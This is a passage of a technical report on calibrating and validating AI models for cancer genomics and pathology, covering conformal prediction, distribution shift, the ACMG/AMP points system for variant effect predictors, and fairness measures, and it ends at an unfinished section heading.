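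In cancer genomics, some of the uncertainty isn't in the model at all. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, note that databases disagree about the same mutation and that many rare mutations have never had a laboratory test. A better language model would retrieve the conflicting evidence more efficiently, but the conflict would remain. (Clinical geneticists have their own ways to calibrate variant predictors, using variants whose effects they already know.)

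### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted probability p, a share p have the outcome:

P(outcome | predicted probability = p) = p

To check a model's confidence, developers group patients by predicted probability and plot each group's observed outcome rate against its average prediction. On the resulting calibration curve, a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the predictions were too high.

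Here are two made-up models that predict response to a drug in the same 200 patients:

| | 100 patients with the higher score | 100 patients with the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who responded | 50% | 10% |
| Prediction of the calibrated model | 50% | 10% |
| Prediction of the overconfident model | 90% | 60% |

Both models rank the patients identically, so both have an AUC of 0.74. Suppose the drug's side effects are worth risking only if the chance of response is at least 40%. A doctor using the calibrated model would treat the 100 patients with the higher score. A doctor using the overconfident model would treat all 200, and half of them would have only a 10% chance of benefiting.

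The Brier score does detect the difference. It is the average squared gap between the prediction p̂ and the outcome y, which is 1 for a response and 0 for none, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ)²

The calibrated model scores 0.17 and the overconfident one 0.375. Predicting the overall response rate of 30% for everyone would score 0.21, so the overconfident model is worse than no model on this measure, despite its AUC.

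Researchers also use the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the size of each group. It is 0.45 for the overconfident model (gaps of 40 and 50 points) and 0 for the calibrated one. But it is also 0 for the person who predicts 30% for everybody, so a low calibration error alone is no evidence that a model is useful.

Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, compared eight image models on six sets of tissue images and found that a higher AUC did not always come with better calibration. When the classifiers built on these models had only 1% of the training labels, H-Optimus-0 had the highest AUC on one lymph-node dataset, 0.982, but ranked seventh of eight for calibration. CLIP, a general model not trained specifically for pathology, had both the lowest AUC and the best calibration on three datasets. On one of these, its classifier put 92% of the test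 images in a single class.

*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports that a thyroid cancer model achieved an AUC close to 0.90 in patients from another hospital, but only about 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted. The calibration slope, ideally 1, was 0.304, which means the predictions were far too extreme. Leaving aside the overestimate of average risk, a predicted risk of 90% would correspond to a real risk of about 66%.

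### Recalibration, and what a new scanner does to it

Developers usually correct miscalibrated probabilities with temperature scaling. They convert each probability to log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), divide z by a single number T, and convert the result back to a probability. They choose T using cases with known outcomes. With T = 2, a prediction of 95% becomes 81%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the ranking of predictions stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change.

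In Koyun's tests, temperature scaling sometimes lowered the calibration error by more than 0.4, but it didn't lower the error in 49 of 288 combinations of model, dataset and amount of labelled data. The predictions were mostly too cautious. When Koyun varied a technical setting of the simple classifier on top of each foundation model, the models' ranking by AUC hardly changed, but their ranking by uncorrected calibration error changed almost completely. A company therefore has to measure the calibration of its own finished model and can't rely on the foundation model's published calibration.

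Recalibration can also fail under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was built on. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained classifiers on top of 15 frozen image models to recognise five types of white blood cell. They trained the classifiers on images from one dataset and tested them on three others from different scanners and laboratories.

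| Test | Average expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| Images from the original dataset | 0.004 |
| Other datasets, no correction | 0.35 |
| Other datasets, temperature fitted on the original dataset | 0.32 |
| Other datasets, temperature fitted on their own labelled images | 0.07 |

The classifiers were already calibrated on the original data, so the temperature fitted there was close to 1 and changed almost nothing. They became confidently wrong elsewhere. The figure of 0.004 may be slightly optimistic because Sharma and Tapadiva had to split the data by image (the public datasets don't consistently identify patients), but that can't explain a gap this large. They also tried a correction that needs no labels from the new laboratory, but combining it with the original temperature still left an error of 0.25.

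More training data from the original source may not make a model's confidence more reliable on new data. When Koyun's classifiers transferred poorly to a new dataset, with an AUC below roughly 0.85, extra labels from the original source made calibration on the new data worse in 86% to 88% of cases.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers digitised the same slides on different scanners. Calibration shifted with the scanner even when the AUC stayed largely stable, so a hospital that monitors only the AUC could miss the shift. Larger models weren't reliably more robust.

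### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Instead of "subtype A, 48%", the doctor would get "A or B". The developer needs a calibration set, which consists of cases with known answers that played no part in training. For a model that sorts tumours into subtypes, a common version works like this:

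1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%.
2. Run the model on the n calibration cases and give each case a score of 1 − p̂(true answer). A high score means that the model gave the true answer a low probability.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 cases and a 10% error rate, k = 200 × 0.9 = 180, so q is the 180th smallest score.
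4. For a new patient x, include every answer y whose score would be no higher than q.

C(x) = {y : 1 − p̂(y | x) ≤ q}

P(true answer is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

If q is 0.55, the set includes every subtype with a probability of at least 0.45. A patient with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for subtypes A, B and C gets the set {A}. Probabilities of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06 give {A, B}. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give an empty set, which suggests that no subtype fits well.

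The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score together with the 199 calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the others, that score is equally likely to hold any of the 200 ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 180 is 180/200, or 90%. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces larger sets.

The counting argument holds only if the calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined cases is equally likely. The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. For any one set of 199 cases, the true coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer) will usually be between 85% and 94%.

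### When the guarantee fails

Data from different hospitals may not meet the exchangeability assumption. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained models on lymph-node slides from three hospitals. Coverage met the target on test data from the same hospitals but not on slides from two others. Coverage also missed the target when they kept the original hospitals and changed only the proportions of tumour and normal tissue. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage there.

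The drop in coverage varies widely. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, one method with a 90% coverage target fell from 90.5% to 65.7% when a model that grades eye disease was tested on an external dataset. Coverage fell much further for the kidney disease models in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), from 97% to between 22% and 25% in another population. Two of those models gave nearly every patient a single answer, which was wrong for about three quarters of them.

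The kidney study proposes using such a fall as an alarm for distribution shift. This is a good idea when the true answer is soon known, as with a cell type that a pathologist can check, but for five-year survival the alarm would come years too late.

Recalibration works if the new laboratory can supply labelled cases. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* used 1,000 labelled images to recalibrate on Raabin, one of the datasets on which Sharma and Tapadiva's classifiers had failed. On another 1,000 Raabin images, coverage was 90.2% for a target of 90% and 94.6% for a target of 95%.

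Even when coverage is right on average, it can be wrong for a particular group. If it is 92% in nine tenths of patients and 72% in the rest, the average is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%. This meets a 90% target, but the error rate is 28% in the smaller group, compared with 8% in the larger one. Mehrtens and colleagues saw this pattern in images of seven skin conditions. Coverage was too high for ordinary moles and too low for the other conditions, including melanoma, the one a doctor would least want to miss.

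Developers can calibrate each group separately if they have enough labelled cases in every group. For a 10% error rate, each group needs at least nine cases to give any usable threshold, and far more to give a stable one. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether developers with that much extra data should use it to improve the model instead. Equal coverage is also only one measure of fairness, and it can conflict with others.

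Treatment decisions often come down to yes or no. Conformal prediction is least informative for these decisions, because a prediction set containing both answers is always correct but doesn't help anyone choose. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a model could reach 90% coverage by answering "both" for 90% of patients and giving a single, wrong answer for each of the other 10%.

### Survival times

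For a survival model, the equivalent of a set is a lower bound, such as the number of days that a patient has a 90% chance of outliving. Many patients are still alive when a study ends, so researchers don't know their full survival times. If a developer treats the last day of follow-up as the day of death, the bounds will be too low.

Hong (2026), in *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds*, tested a censoring-aware correction to the lower predictive bounds of tissue-slide models. The typical bound rose from 135 to 313 days in one kidney cancer group, with an estimated coverage of 91.3%, and from 39 to 109 days in lung adenocarcinoma, with an estimated coverage of 92.2%. A separate patient-level analysis found an average gain of 174 days for the kidney group (95% interval 137 to 212), but only 7 days for the lung group (−24 to 35).

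The benefit depends on the cancer, and a bound of 109 days would rarely help a doctor choose between lung cancer treatments. The coverage figures also depend on assumptions about patients whose follow-up ended early. In an external lung cancer group, estimated coverage was 101%, although true coverage cannot exceed 100%.

### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

A hospital can also let the model abstain, so that a person decides the uncertain cases. In the white blood cell study, the model abstains when its conformal set is empty or contains several answers. Abstaining reduces errors only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and if the person does better than the model on the cases it leaves to them.

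In a hypothetical example, a model is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients. The hospital sends the 200 least certain cases, which include 60 of the errors, to a pathologist. The model decides the other 800 and gets 40 wrong, so its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If the pathologist gets 30 of the 200 wrong, the total falls from 100 errors to 70. But these are hard cases, and if the pathologist gets 70 wrong, the total rises to 110. The model's error rate is 5% in both scenarios, which is why the FDA's request to test the human and the model together matters.

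Developers can plot the error rate among the cases the model decides against the share it decides, and choose a cut-off from the curve. To include the cost of the pathologist's time, they can compute:

total cost = (number of errors × cost of an error) + (number of referrals × cost of a review)

If one error counts as much as 20 reviews, the model alone, with 100 errors, has a total burden of 100 × 20 = 2,000 units. Referring 200 cases for review lowers the total to 70 × 20 + 200 = 1,600 if 70 errors remain, but raises it to 110 × 20 + 200 = 2,400 if 110 remain. Delays to treatment would add to the burden of each referral.

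*An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, which covers models of radiotherapy outcomes, suggests choosing a cut-off at which accepted predictions are 90% to 95% accurate. The patients studied came from one institution, so the cut-off might not hold elsewhere. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* also warns against assuming that one cut-off will suit every setting.

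Mehrtens and colleagues call it a misuse of conformal sets to accept every set with a single answer and refer the rest, because the guarantee applies to all patients together and does not apply separately to those with single answers. They recommend selective classification, which sets a confidence cut-off so that accuracy among the accepted cases reaches a target with a chosen probability. This can need a lot of data. For the lymph-node images, they could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

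Neither method helps when a model is confidently wrong. On one of Sharma and Tapadiva's new datasets, two classifiers recognised only 16% to 20% of lymphocytes and labelled many of the others as neutrophils. A confidence cut-off would presumably miss many of those errors.

Showing doctors a confidence score and letting them decide what to do also has problems. Hekler and Buettner report that clinicians often struggle to interpret uncertainty and may ignore it. One doctor may consider a score of 0.7 reliable enough to act on while another does not. An agreed referral rule at least means that cases with the same score are handled consistently.

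### No required method

Neither the FDA nor the EU requires a particular method for estimating uncertainty. The FDA's nonbinding draft endorses no specific AI technique. Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require developers to state a high-risk system's limitations, and Hekler and Buettner treat uncertainty estimates as the way to meet that requirement. Koyun reads the FDA's machine-learning principles for devices as requiring calibrated probabilities "in practice". Both readings are sensible, but they are interpretations.

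Leaving the method open is reasonable, since the best choice depends on the outcome and the available data. The FDA's draft is weaker on what companies should measure. Its examples of performance metrics include the AUC, sensitivity and predictive values, but not the Brier score or any other measure of calibration. The FDA asks companies to explain "any calibration of the AI model", but it uses the term to mean adjusting a trained model's output to improve accuracy or repeatability. It also asks how well predictions agree with observed data. A company could show this with a calibration curve, but it might submit only a table of correct and incorrect labels.

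If the company sends home people whose predicted risk of a reaction to Drug A is below 1%, but the model predicts half the true risk for everyone, some of those sent home will have a true risk of almost 2%. This error wouldn't show up in the AUC, so the FDA's reviewers would need to see observed reaction rates among people with predicted risks near the cut-off.

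## How does a genetic variant predictor's score become clinical evidence?

The FDA's draft leaves open how high a model's score must be to count as evidence and how much weight that evidence should get. Clinical geneticists have answered both questions for variant effect predictors, models that estimate whether a change in a gene damages the protein it encodes. Most of this work concerns missense variants, which replace one amino acid in a protein with another.

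To decide which variants cause disease, many laboratories follow the 2015 ACMG/AMP recommendations from two professional bodies, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. These recommendations are not legally binding. A laboratory collects the evidence on a variant and assigns it to one of five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign.

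A variant's classification can decide treatment. For some patients with breast cancer, the drug olaparib is an option only if they have inherited a harmful variant in the gene BRCA1 or BRCA2. Healthy carriers of such a variant may choose to have their ovaries or breasts removed to prevent cancer. Doctors should not base either decision on an uncertain variant, but about 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public database of laboratories' classifications, are uncertain, according to *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026).

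Doctors sometimes misread an uncertain result as a harmful one, which can lead to inappropriate care. Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026) note in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* that the uncertain class covers variants with a 10% to 90% probability of being harmful. Of the variants that laboratories later reclassify, 75% to 95% move towards benign.

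### From evidence to points

The rules list 28 criteria, such as how common the variant is in the general population, whether affected family members carry it, and what it does in laboratory experiments. Each criterion has a strength as evidence. The 2015 version gave computer predictions the lowest strength, "supporting", and only if several tools agreed.

Tavtigian and colleagues gave the rules a mathematical form in 2018 and turned it into a points system in 2020, as described by Laner (2026), in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it occurs with pathogenic variants than with benign ones. The laboratory starts from a prior probability that the variant is pathogenic, converts it to odds, and multiplies:

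posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = c^(points/8)

A variant is classified as pathogenic with 10 or more points, likely pathogenic with 6 to 9, uncertain with 0 to 5, and likely benign or benign below 0. The constant c is the likelihood ratio of one piece of very strong evidence. Tavtigian and colleagues assumed a 10% prior probability of pathogenicity, based on clinical experience, and used c = 350. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) estimated a prior of 4.41% and therefore needed c = 1,124.

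| Strength | Points | Likelihood ratio, prior of 10% | Likelihood ratio, prior of 4.41% | Probability from this evidence alone, prior of 4.41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 2.406 | 10.0% |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 5.790 | 21.1% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 33.53 | 60.7% |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 1,124 | 98.1% |

A prior of 4.41% means odds of 0.0441/0.9559 = 0.0461. Six points multiply these by 1,124^(6/8) ≈ 194, which gives odds of about 8.95, or a probability of 90%. The older constants also give 90% for six points, so both versions set the threshold for "likely pathogenic" at the same probability.

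The choice of constants can change how strong a single tool's evidence appears. A likelihood ratio of 20 is strong evidence with the older constants but only moderate with the newer ones. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, a 2025 study of a newer predictor, still used the older constants, 10% and 350, so a lower likelihood ratio counts as strong evidence in that study.

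### One variant, step by step

Faults in the gene CYP1B1 can cause glaucoma in infants. *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* lists four pieces of evidence on p.Arg117Pro, a variant that puts proline in place of arginine at position 117 of the protein. With the newer constants, the probability rises like this:

| Evidence (code in the rules) | Points | Probability so far |
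|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 4.4% |
| Occurs in a patient whose other copy of the gene is also faulty (PM3) | 2 | 21% |
| Another change at the same position is pathogenic (PM5) | 2 | 61% |
| Absent or very rare in the general population (PM2, supporting) | 1 | 79% |
| Computer prediction of damage (PP3, supporting) | 1 | 90% |

The prediction moves the variant from uncertain, with five points, to likely pathogenic. Even a prediction with the lowest strength in the rules can therefore decide a variant's class.

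Other evidence can also outweigh the predictor. For p.Tyr81Asn in the same gene, a computer prediction counts as moderate evidence of harm (+2), but the variant is more common in the population than expected if it caused the disease (−4). The total is −2, which classifies the variant as likely benign.

Even a strong prediction gives only four points, or 61%, so it is not enough by itself to classify a variant as likely pathogenic. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) describes a laboratory that requires at least two independent lines of evidence for a pathogenic or likely pathogenic classification.

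### How a score earns its strength

A predictor's raw score isn't a probability. A REVEL score of 0.7 out of 1, for example, does not mean that 70% of variants with that score are pathogenic. Pejaver and colleagues worked out what the scores of 13 predictors mean on behalf of ClinGen, a consortium that sets standards for the clinical use of genetic data.

The prior is an estimate of the share of pathogenic variants among rare variants in disease genes in gnomAD, a database of variants found in the general population. To estimate it, the researchers repeatedly picked a known pathogenic variant and removed the most similar gnomAD variant from the set. The matches were close while the set still contained pathogenic variants and became noticeably worse after 4.41% of the variants had been removed, so the researchers took 4.41% as the pathogenic share. The share is presumably higher among people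 tested because they are ill, which is one argument for the older prior of 10%.

They then calibrated each predictor as follows:

1. Take variants that laboratories had classified in ClinVar by December 2019, and remove any that the predictors' developers were known to have used for training. This left 11,834 variants from 1,914 genes.
2. For each score s, collect the variants with scores close to s. Each window had to hold at least 100 classified variants and 3% of the gnomAD variants, with smaller numbers at the ends of the scale.
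3. Give the benign variants extra weight, because ClinVar contains a much larger share of pathogenic variants than the population does.
4. Calculate the weighted share of pathogenic variants in the window. This is the local posterior probability.
5. Repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples to find a cautious lower bound. The threshold for supporting evidence is the lowest score from which this bound stays above 10.0%. For moderate and strong evidence, it has to stay above 21.1% and 60.7%.

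Written as a formula, with lr(s) for the local likelihood ratio:

lr(s) = p(s | pathogenic) / p(s | benign)

P(pathogenic | s) = 0.0441 × lr(s) / (0.0441 × lr(s) + 0.9559)

Step 3 makes a large difference. Suppose a calibration set has 4,000 pathogenic and 8,000 benign variants, and a window contains 60 pathogenic and 40 benign ones. Then lr = (60/4,000)/(40/8,000) = 3. Although 60% of the variants in the window are pathogenic, the formula gives a variant with this score a 12% chance of being pathogenic, which is barely supporting evidence.

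REVEL's thresholds were 0.644 for supporting, 0.773 for moderate and 0.932 for strong evidence of pathogenicity. Three other predictors (BayesDel, MutPred2 and VEST4) also reached the strong level. The team checked the thresholds on 9,114 variants that entered ClinVar during the following year, and each of the four predictors' strong ranges exceeded the required likelihood ratio.

Some commonly used cut-offs performed poorly. Laboratories often treated a score of 20 from CADD, an older predictor, as a sign that a variant was damaging. The local likelihood ratio at that score was 0.157, which is moderate evidence that a variant is benign.

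Some geneticists worried that the new thresholds would produce too many strong results. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* examined the genomes of 300 people in rare-disease research and found a median of one variant with a strong result per person, with a range of zero to four. That seems manageable because each variant still needs other evidence. Not everyone has adopted the change, and İlgen and colleagues still describe computer predictions as supporting evidence only.

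### AlphaMissense, ESM1b and newer models

In 2025 the ClinGen group applied the same method to three newer predictors. AlphaMissense comes from Google DeepMind and builds on its protein-structure model. ESM1b is a language model trained on protein sequences, and VARITY_R is a predictor for rare variants. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, report these thresholds for evidence of pathogenicity:

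| Predictor | Supporting | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense | 0.792 or more | 0.906 or more | 0.990 or more |
| ESM1b | −10.7 or less | −12.2 or less | −24.0 or less |
| VARITY_R | 0.675 or more | 0.842 or more | 0.965 or more |

AlphaMissense's developers labelled variants "likely pathogenic" from a score of 0.564, but that score does not count as evidence on the ClinGen scale. Neither does ESM1b's recommended cut-off of −7.5. An ESM1b score of −24 or lower counts as strong evidence, but no variant in the later test set scored that low, so the category is nearly useless in practice. The three newer predictors offered at best modest improvements over the four older ones.

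The team also tried EVE, a model that learns from the evolution of related proteins, but did not recommend it. EVE had no scores for about half of the benign variants in the calibration set, and the genes it left out had an unusual balance of pathogenic and benign variants.

Laboratories can't use these thresholds for genome models such as Evo 2 and AlphaGenome, because the thresholds apply to particular predictors of missense variants. AlphaGenome also covers variants outside genes and makes several predictions about each one. To calibrate it in the same way, researchers would have to decide how to reduce these predictions to one score before seeing which method gave the best result. They would also need enough non-coding variants with well-established classifications. Noll-Walker and Chen want predictions from such models combined with inheritance patterns, patients' symptoms, laboratory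 experiments and expert judgement, as the ACMG/AMP rules already do with missense predictions.

### Testing predictors on their own labels

Removing the training variants prevents the most obvious data leakage. For predictors like REVEL, which combine the scores of other tools, Pejaver and colleagues also removed the variants used to train those tools, where the lists were available. But they removed individual variants rather than whole genes, so a predictor may still have learned from other variants in the same protein.

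The labels used for calibration are a harder problem because some of them already depend on the predictor. The CYP1B1 variant p.Arg117Pro is listed in ClinVar as likely pathogenic, but it would be classified as uncertain without the computer prediction. Anyone who uses this variant to calibrate the same predictor is partly comparing the predictor with itself. If the predictor had scored the variant as benign, the variant would have stayed uncertain and would not have entered the calibration set.

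Chen and colleagues avoided this circularity by using variants classified by ClinGen's expert panels, which record every piece of evidence behind their classifications. They discarded the computer predictions and kept only the variants that could still be classified from the remaining evidence. In the 16 genes with at least ten such variants, evidence from REVEL, with thresholds fitted to each gene, agreed with the classifications 83% to 100% of the time. This is good evidence that circularity doesn't explain most of the predictors' success. However, variants with that much other evidence may be easier to predict than the ones laboratories need help with.

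### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, given the variant's true class. Predictors often give high scores to changes in parts of a protein that have changed little during evolution. The rules have a separate criterion, PM1, for variants in a critical region, and it often reflects the same conservation. PM1 at moderate strength and a strong prediction would total six points, enough for "likely pathogenic". Pejaver and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the two together to four points, which leaves the variant classified as uncertain.

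They set no such limit for PM5, the criterion about other pathogenic changes at the same position, although they mention that it may also overlap with predictions. A predictor trained on known variants could have learned that changes at position 117 are harmful, in which case the laboratory would have counted the same evidence twice for p.Arg117Pro. The variant has exactly the six points it needs, so losing even one because of overlap would leave it short.

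A laboratory can also inflate the evidence by trying several predictors and reporting the most convincing one. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* (2024) examined 912 variants that existing computational evidence suggested were benign, and AlphaMissense called 144 of them pathogenic. ClinGen recommends choosing one predictor before seeing any scores. For the same reason, Pejaver and colleagues advise against requiring several tools to agree unless someone has calibrated the combination.

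### Thresholds that fit the average gene

The 4.41% prior is an average over thousands of genes. Chen and colleagues estimated separate priors for 648 genes and found values from nearly 0% to 32.2%, with a median of 5%. A likelihood ratio of 33.53 gives a 61% probability that a variant is pathogenic with the average prior, but 25% in a gene with a prior of 1% and 94% in a gene with a prior of 32.2%.

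The evidence a score provides also varies by gene. In MSH2, where harmful variants cause Lynch syndrome, a hereditary cancer risk, REVEL's general thresholds gave evidence in the right direction for only 53% of variants with a known class. Thresholds fitted to MSH2 raised this to 93%. In BRCA1, *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* (2025) found that AlphaMissense scores of 0.75 or more had a likelihood ratio of about 7, which is moderate evidence. The general thresholds give no points for a score of 0.75. The ratio is an average over all scores of 0.75 or more, so the evidence for a variant at the cut-off is probably weaker.

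Most genes have too few classified variants for a predictor to be calibrated on each gene separately. Chen and colleagues did this for 132 genes, about 3% of those with a reasonably established link to disease. For another 2,637 genes, they pooled variants from parts of different proteins where a predictor's scores had a similar distribution.

The researchers then replaced the computational evidence in the expert panels' records with their own. In 23 genes calibrated separately, REVEL reduced the number of uncertain variants from 135 to 103, and no variant moved from benign to pathogenic or the reverse. The pooled approach is less convincing. On variants that the panels could classify without any prediction, it was about as accurate as the general thresholds, and it did better in seven of 14 genes. For now, the case for gene-specific thresholds is strong where the data exist and fairly weak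 elsewhere. ClinGen's recommendations already allow expert panels to set their own thresholds. The panels also adapt other criteria. For the Lynch syndrome genes, they treat only 18 of the 28 criteria as applicable, according to the 2026 review *Lynch Syndrome*.

### The revised standards

The two associations are preparing version 4.0 of the rules with ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists. The draft incorporates the points system, uses flow diagrams to prevent double counting of evidence, and divides the uncertain class into low, middle and high. A variant would count as benign at −4 points. Under the older constants, that score corresponds to a 0.6% probability that the variant is pathogenic, which is below the draft's limit of 1%.

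*Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, reports an early pilot in which laboratories classified 30 variants from the same evidence. For 28 of them, more than 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, uncertain or on the benign side. However, for four variants, more than a fifth of the participants disagreed with the class that the rules produced. Three of these four were classified as "likely benign" based on a single point.

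A third pilot began on 14 July 2026, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026). ClinGen still labels the standards a draft and warns laboratories not to use the accompanying calculator for patients.

### What other biological models would need

A model that predicts from a pathology slide whether a tumour has a certain mutation could probably be calibrated the same way. Sequencing gives the true answer independently of the model, and hospitals can collect thousands of cases. The calibrators would need the prior probability of the mutation among the patients who will have the test. They should also be independent of the developer, because developers' own cut-offs performed poorly for variants. The thresholds would apply only to the frozen model used in the calibration, so a new version, or a scanner that shifts the scores, would require new thresholds.

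Combining the score with other evidence would be harder. Oncologists have no points system for how much a slide score adds to tumour stage and grade. Someone would have to build one and account for the overlap between the slide score and grade, because a model that analyses tissue has very likely learned to recognise grade.

A more basic problem with models for choosing between treatments is that no patient comes with a label for which of two drugs works better, whereas a laboratory with enough evidence can label a variant as pathogenic or not. Calibrating such a model would mean estimating the average gain among patients with similar scores in a randomised trial, which takes far more data. Suppose 100 trial patients fall within a narrow range of scores, 50 on each drug, and 60% respond to A but only 40% to B. The estimated gain from A is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval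 from about 1 to 39. ClinGen's method needs an estimate like this around every score, and few trials are large enough to supply even one.

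## Does the model work equally well for all patients?

ClinGen's general thresholds, like most accuracy figures, are averages over everyone in the data. A model can meet them and still be unreliable for patients whose ancestry, sex or age group is rare in that data. Most research on this problem in biological models concerns race and ancestry. Race is a social category that patients usually report themselves, whereas genetic ancestry is an estimate from DNA of which populations a person's ancestors belonged to.

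### How bias enters a model

Developers can only train models on data from people whom researchers have sampled. In 2019, Martin and colleagues reported in *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities* that people of European descent made up about 79% of participants in studies linking DNA variants to traits, but only 16% of the world's population. The variant databases ClinVar and gnomAD also have gaps for under-represented populations, according to İlgen and colleagues.

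A collection of patient samples can match a country's population and still contain too few people from small groups. In 2016, Spratt and colleagues examined 5,729 tumour samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas. About 77% came from white patients, 12% from Black patients and 3% from Asian patients, which is fairly close to the US population. But apart from Black patients with breast cancer, no minority group had enough samples for researchers to detect a mutation occurring in 10% of its tumours above the background rate.

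Labels can be biased too. *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (Manrai et al., 2016) describes patients whose laboratory tests had found a variant thought to cause hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. All of the patients were of African or unspecified ancestry, and geneticists later reclassified all the variants as benign. The variants are fairly common in Black Americans, and simulations suggested that including even a few Black participants in the original control groups would probably have prevented the mistake. A model trained on the old labels would have learned the error, and a test using the same labels would have counted the error as correct. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls this the "biased ruler" effect.

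Finally, developers may choose an outcome that is a poor substitute for health. The standard example, though not a biological model, is a widely used program that identified patients who needed extra care by predicting their medical costs. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were, because less money was spent on them than on equally ill White patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those offered extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Slide models that predict survival face a similar risk, because survival also depends on how soon patients reached a hospital and what treatment they could afford. The model may then link poor survival to the tumour when poor care caused it.

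### Four definitions of equal performance

"Works equally well" can mean at least four things:

- **Equal sensitivity:** the model finds the same share of true responders in each group.
- **Equal false positive rates:** it wrongly flags the same share of non-responders in each group.
- **Equal predictive value:** a flagged patient is equally likely to respond, whichever group they belong to.
- **Calibration within groups:** among patients with a predicted probability of 40%, about 40% respond in every group.

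When a condition is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model can't have the first three at once. Let p be the share of a group that has the condition, TPR the sensitivity, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the positive predictive value. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags N × p × TPR. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people without the condition gives a formula that Chouldechova published in 2017:

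FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here is a model with the same sensitivity (80%) and the same predictive value (60%) in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group with 30% prevalence | Group with 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 160 | 53 |
| False positive rate | 160/700 = 23% | 53/900 = 6% |

A healthy person in the first group is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in the second. The developer could instead equalise the false positive rates, at 10% for example, while keeping the sensitivity at 80%, but the predictive value would then be 77% in the first group and 47% in the second. Better engineering can't remove this conflict unless the model makes no false positive errors, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most for each treatment decision.

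### Which measure suits a treatment decision?

For most treatment decisions, calibration within groups is the best place to start. A doctor weighs a drug's likely benefit against its side effects, and can only do that if a predicted 40% chance of response means the same for every patient. If the model is calibrated in both groups and the doctor applies the same cut-off, two patients with the same predicted chance get the same treatment. Their groups may still have different false positive rates because they contain different proportions of high-risk patients.

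A model can be calibrated in every group of patients and still work much better for some groups than for others. Suppose that 30% of patients in each of two groups respond to a drug, and that the drug is worth taking if the chance of response is at least 40%. In the first group, the model correctly gives half the patients a 50% chance and the other half 10%. In the second group, its predictions can't distinguish between patients, and everyone gets 30%. The model is calibrated in both groups, but 25 of every 30 responders in the first group get the drug, while none in the second do. A developer therefore needs to report sensitivity within each group as well as calibration, especially when a negative result means withholding an effective treatment.

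Neither measure helps if the model is trained to predict the wrong outcome. For example, a model can be perfectly calibrated to medical costs and still misjudge how much care patients need. When a model chooses between two drugs, the predicted benefit of one over the other has to be calibrated separately in each group, which takes even more trial patients than calibrating it overall.

### Genomes: accuracy falls with distance from the training data

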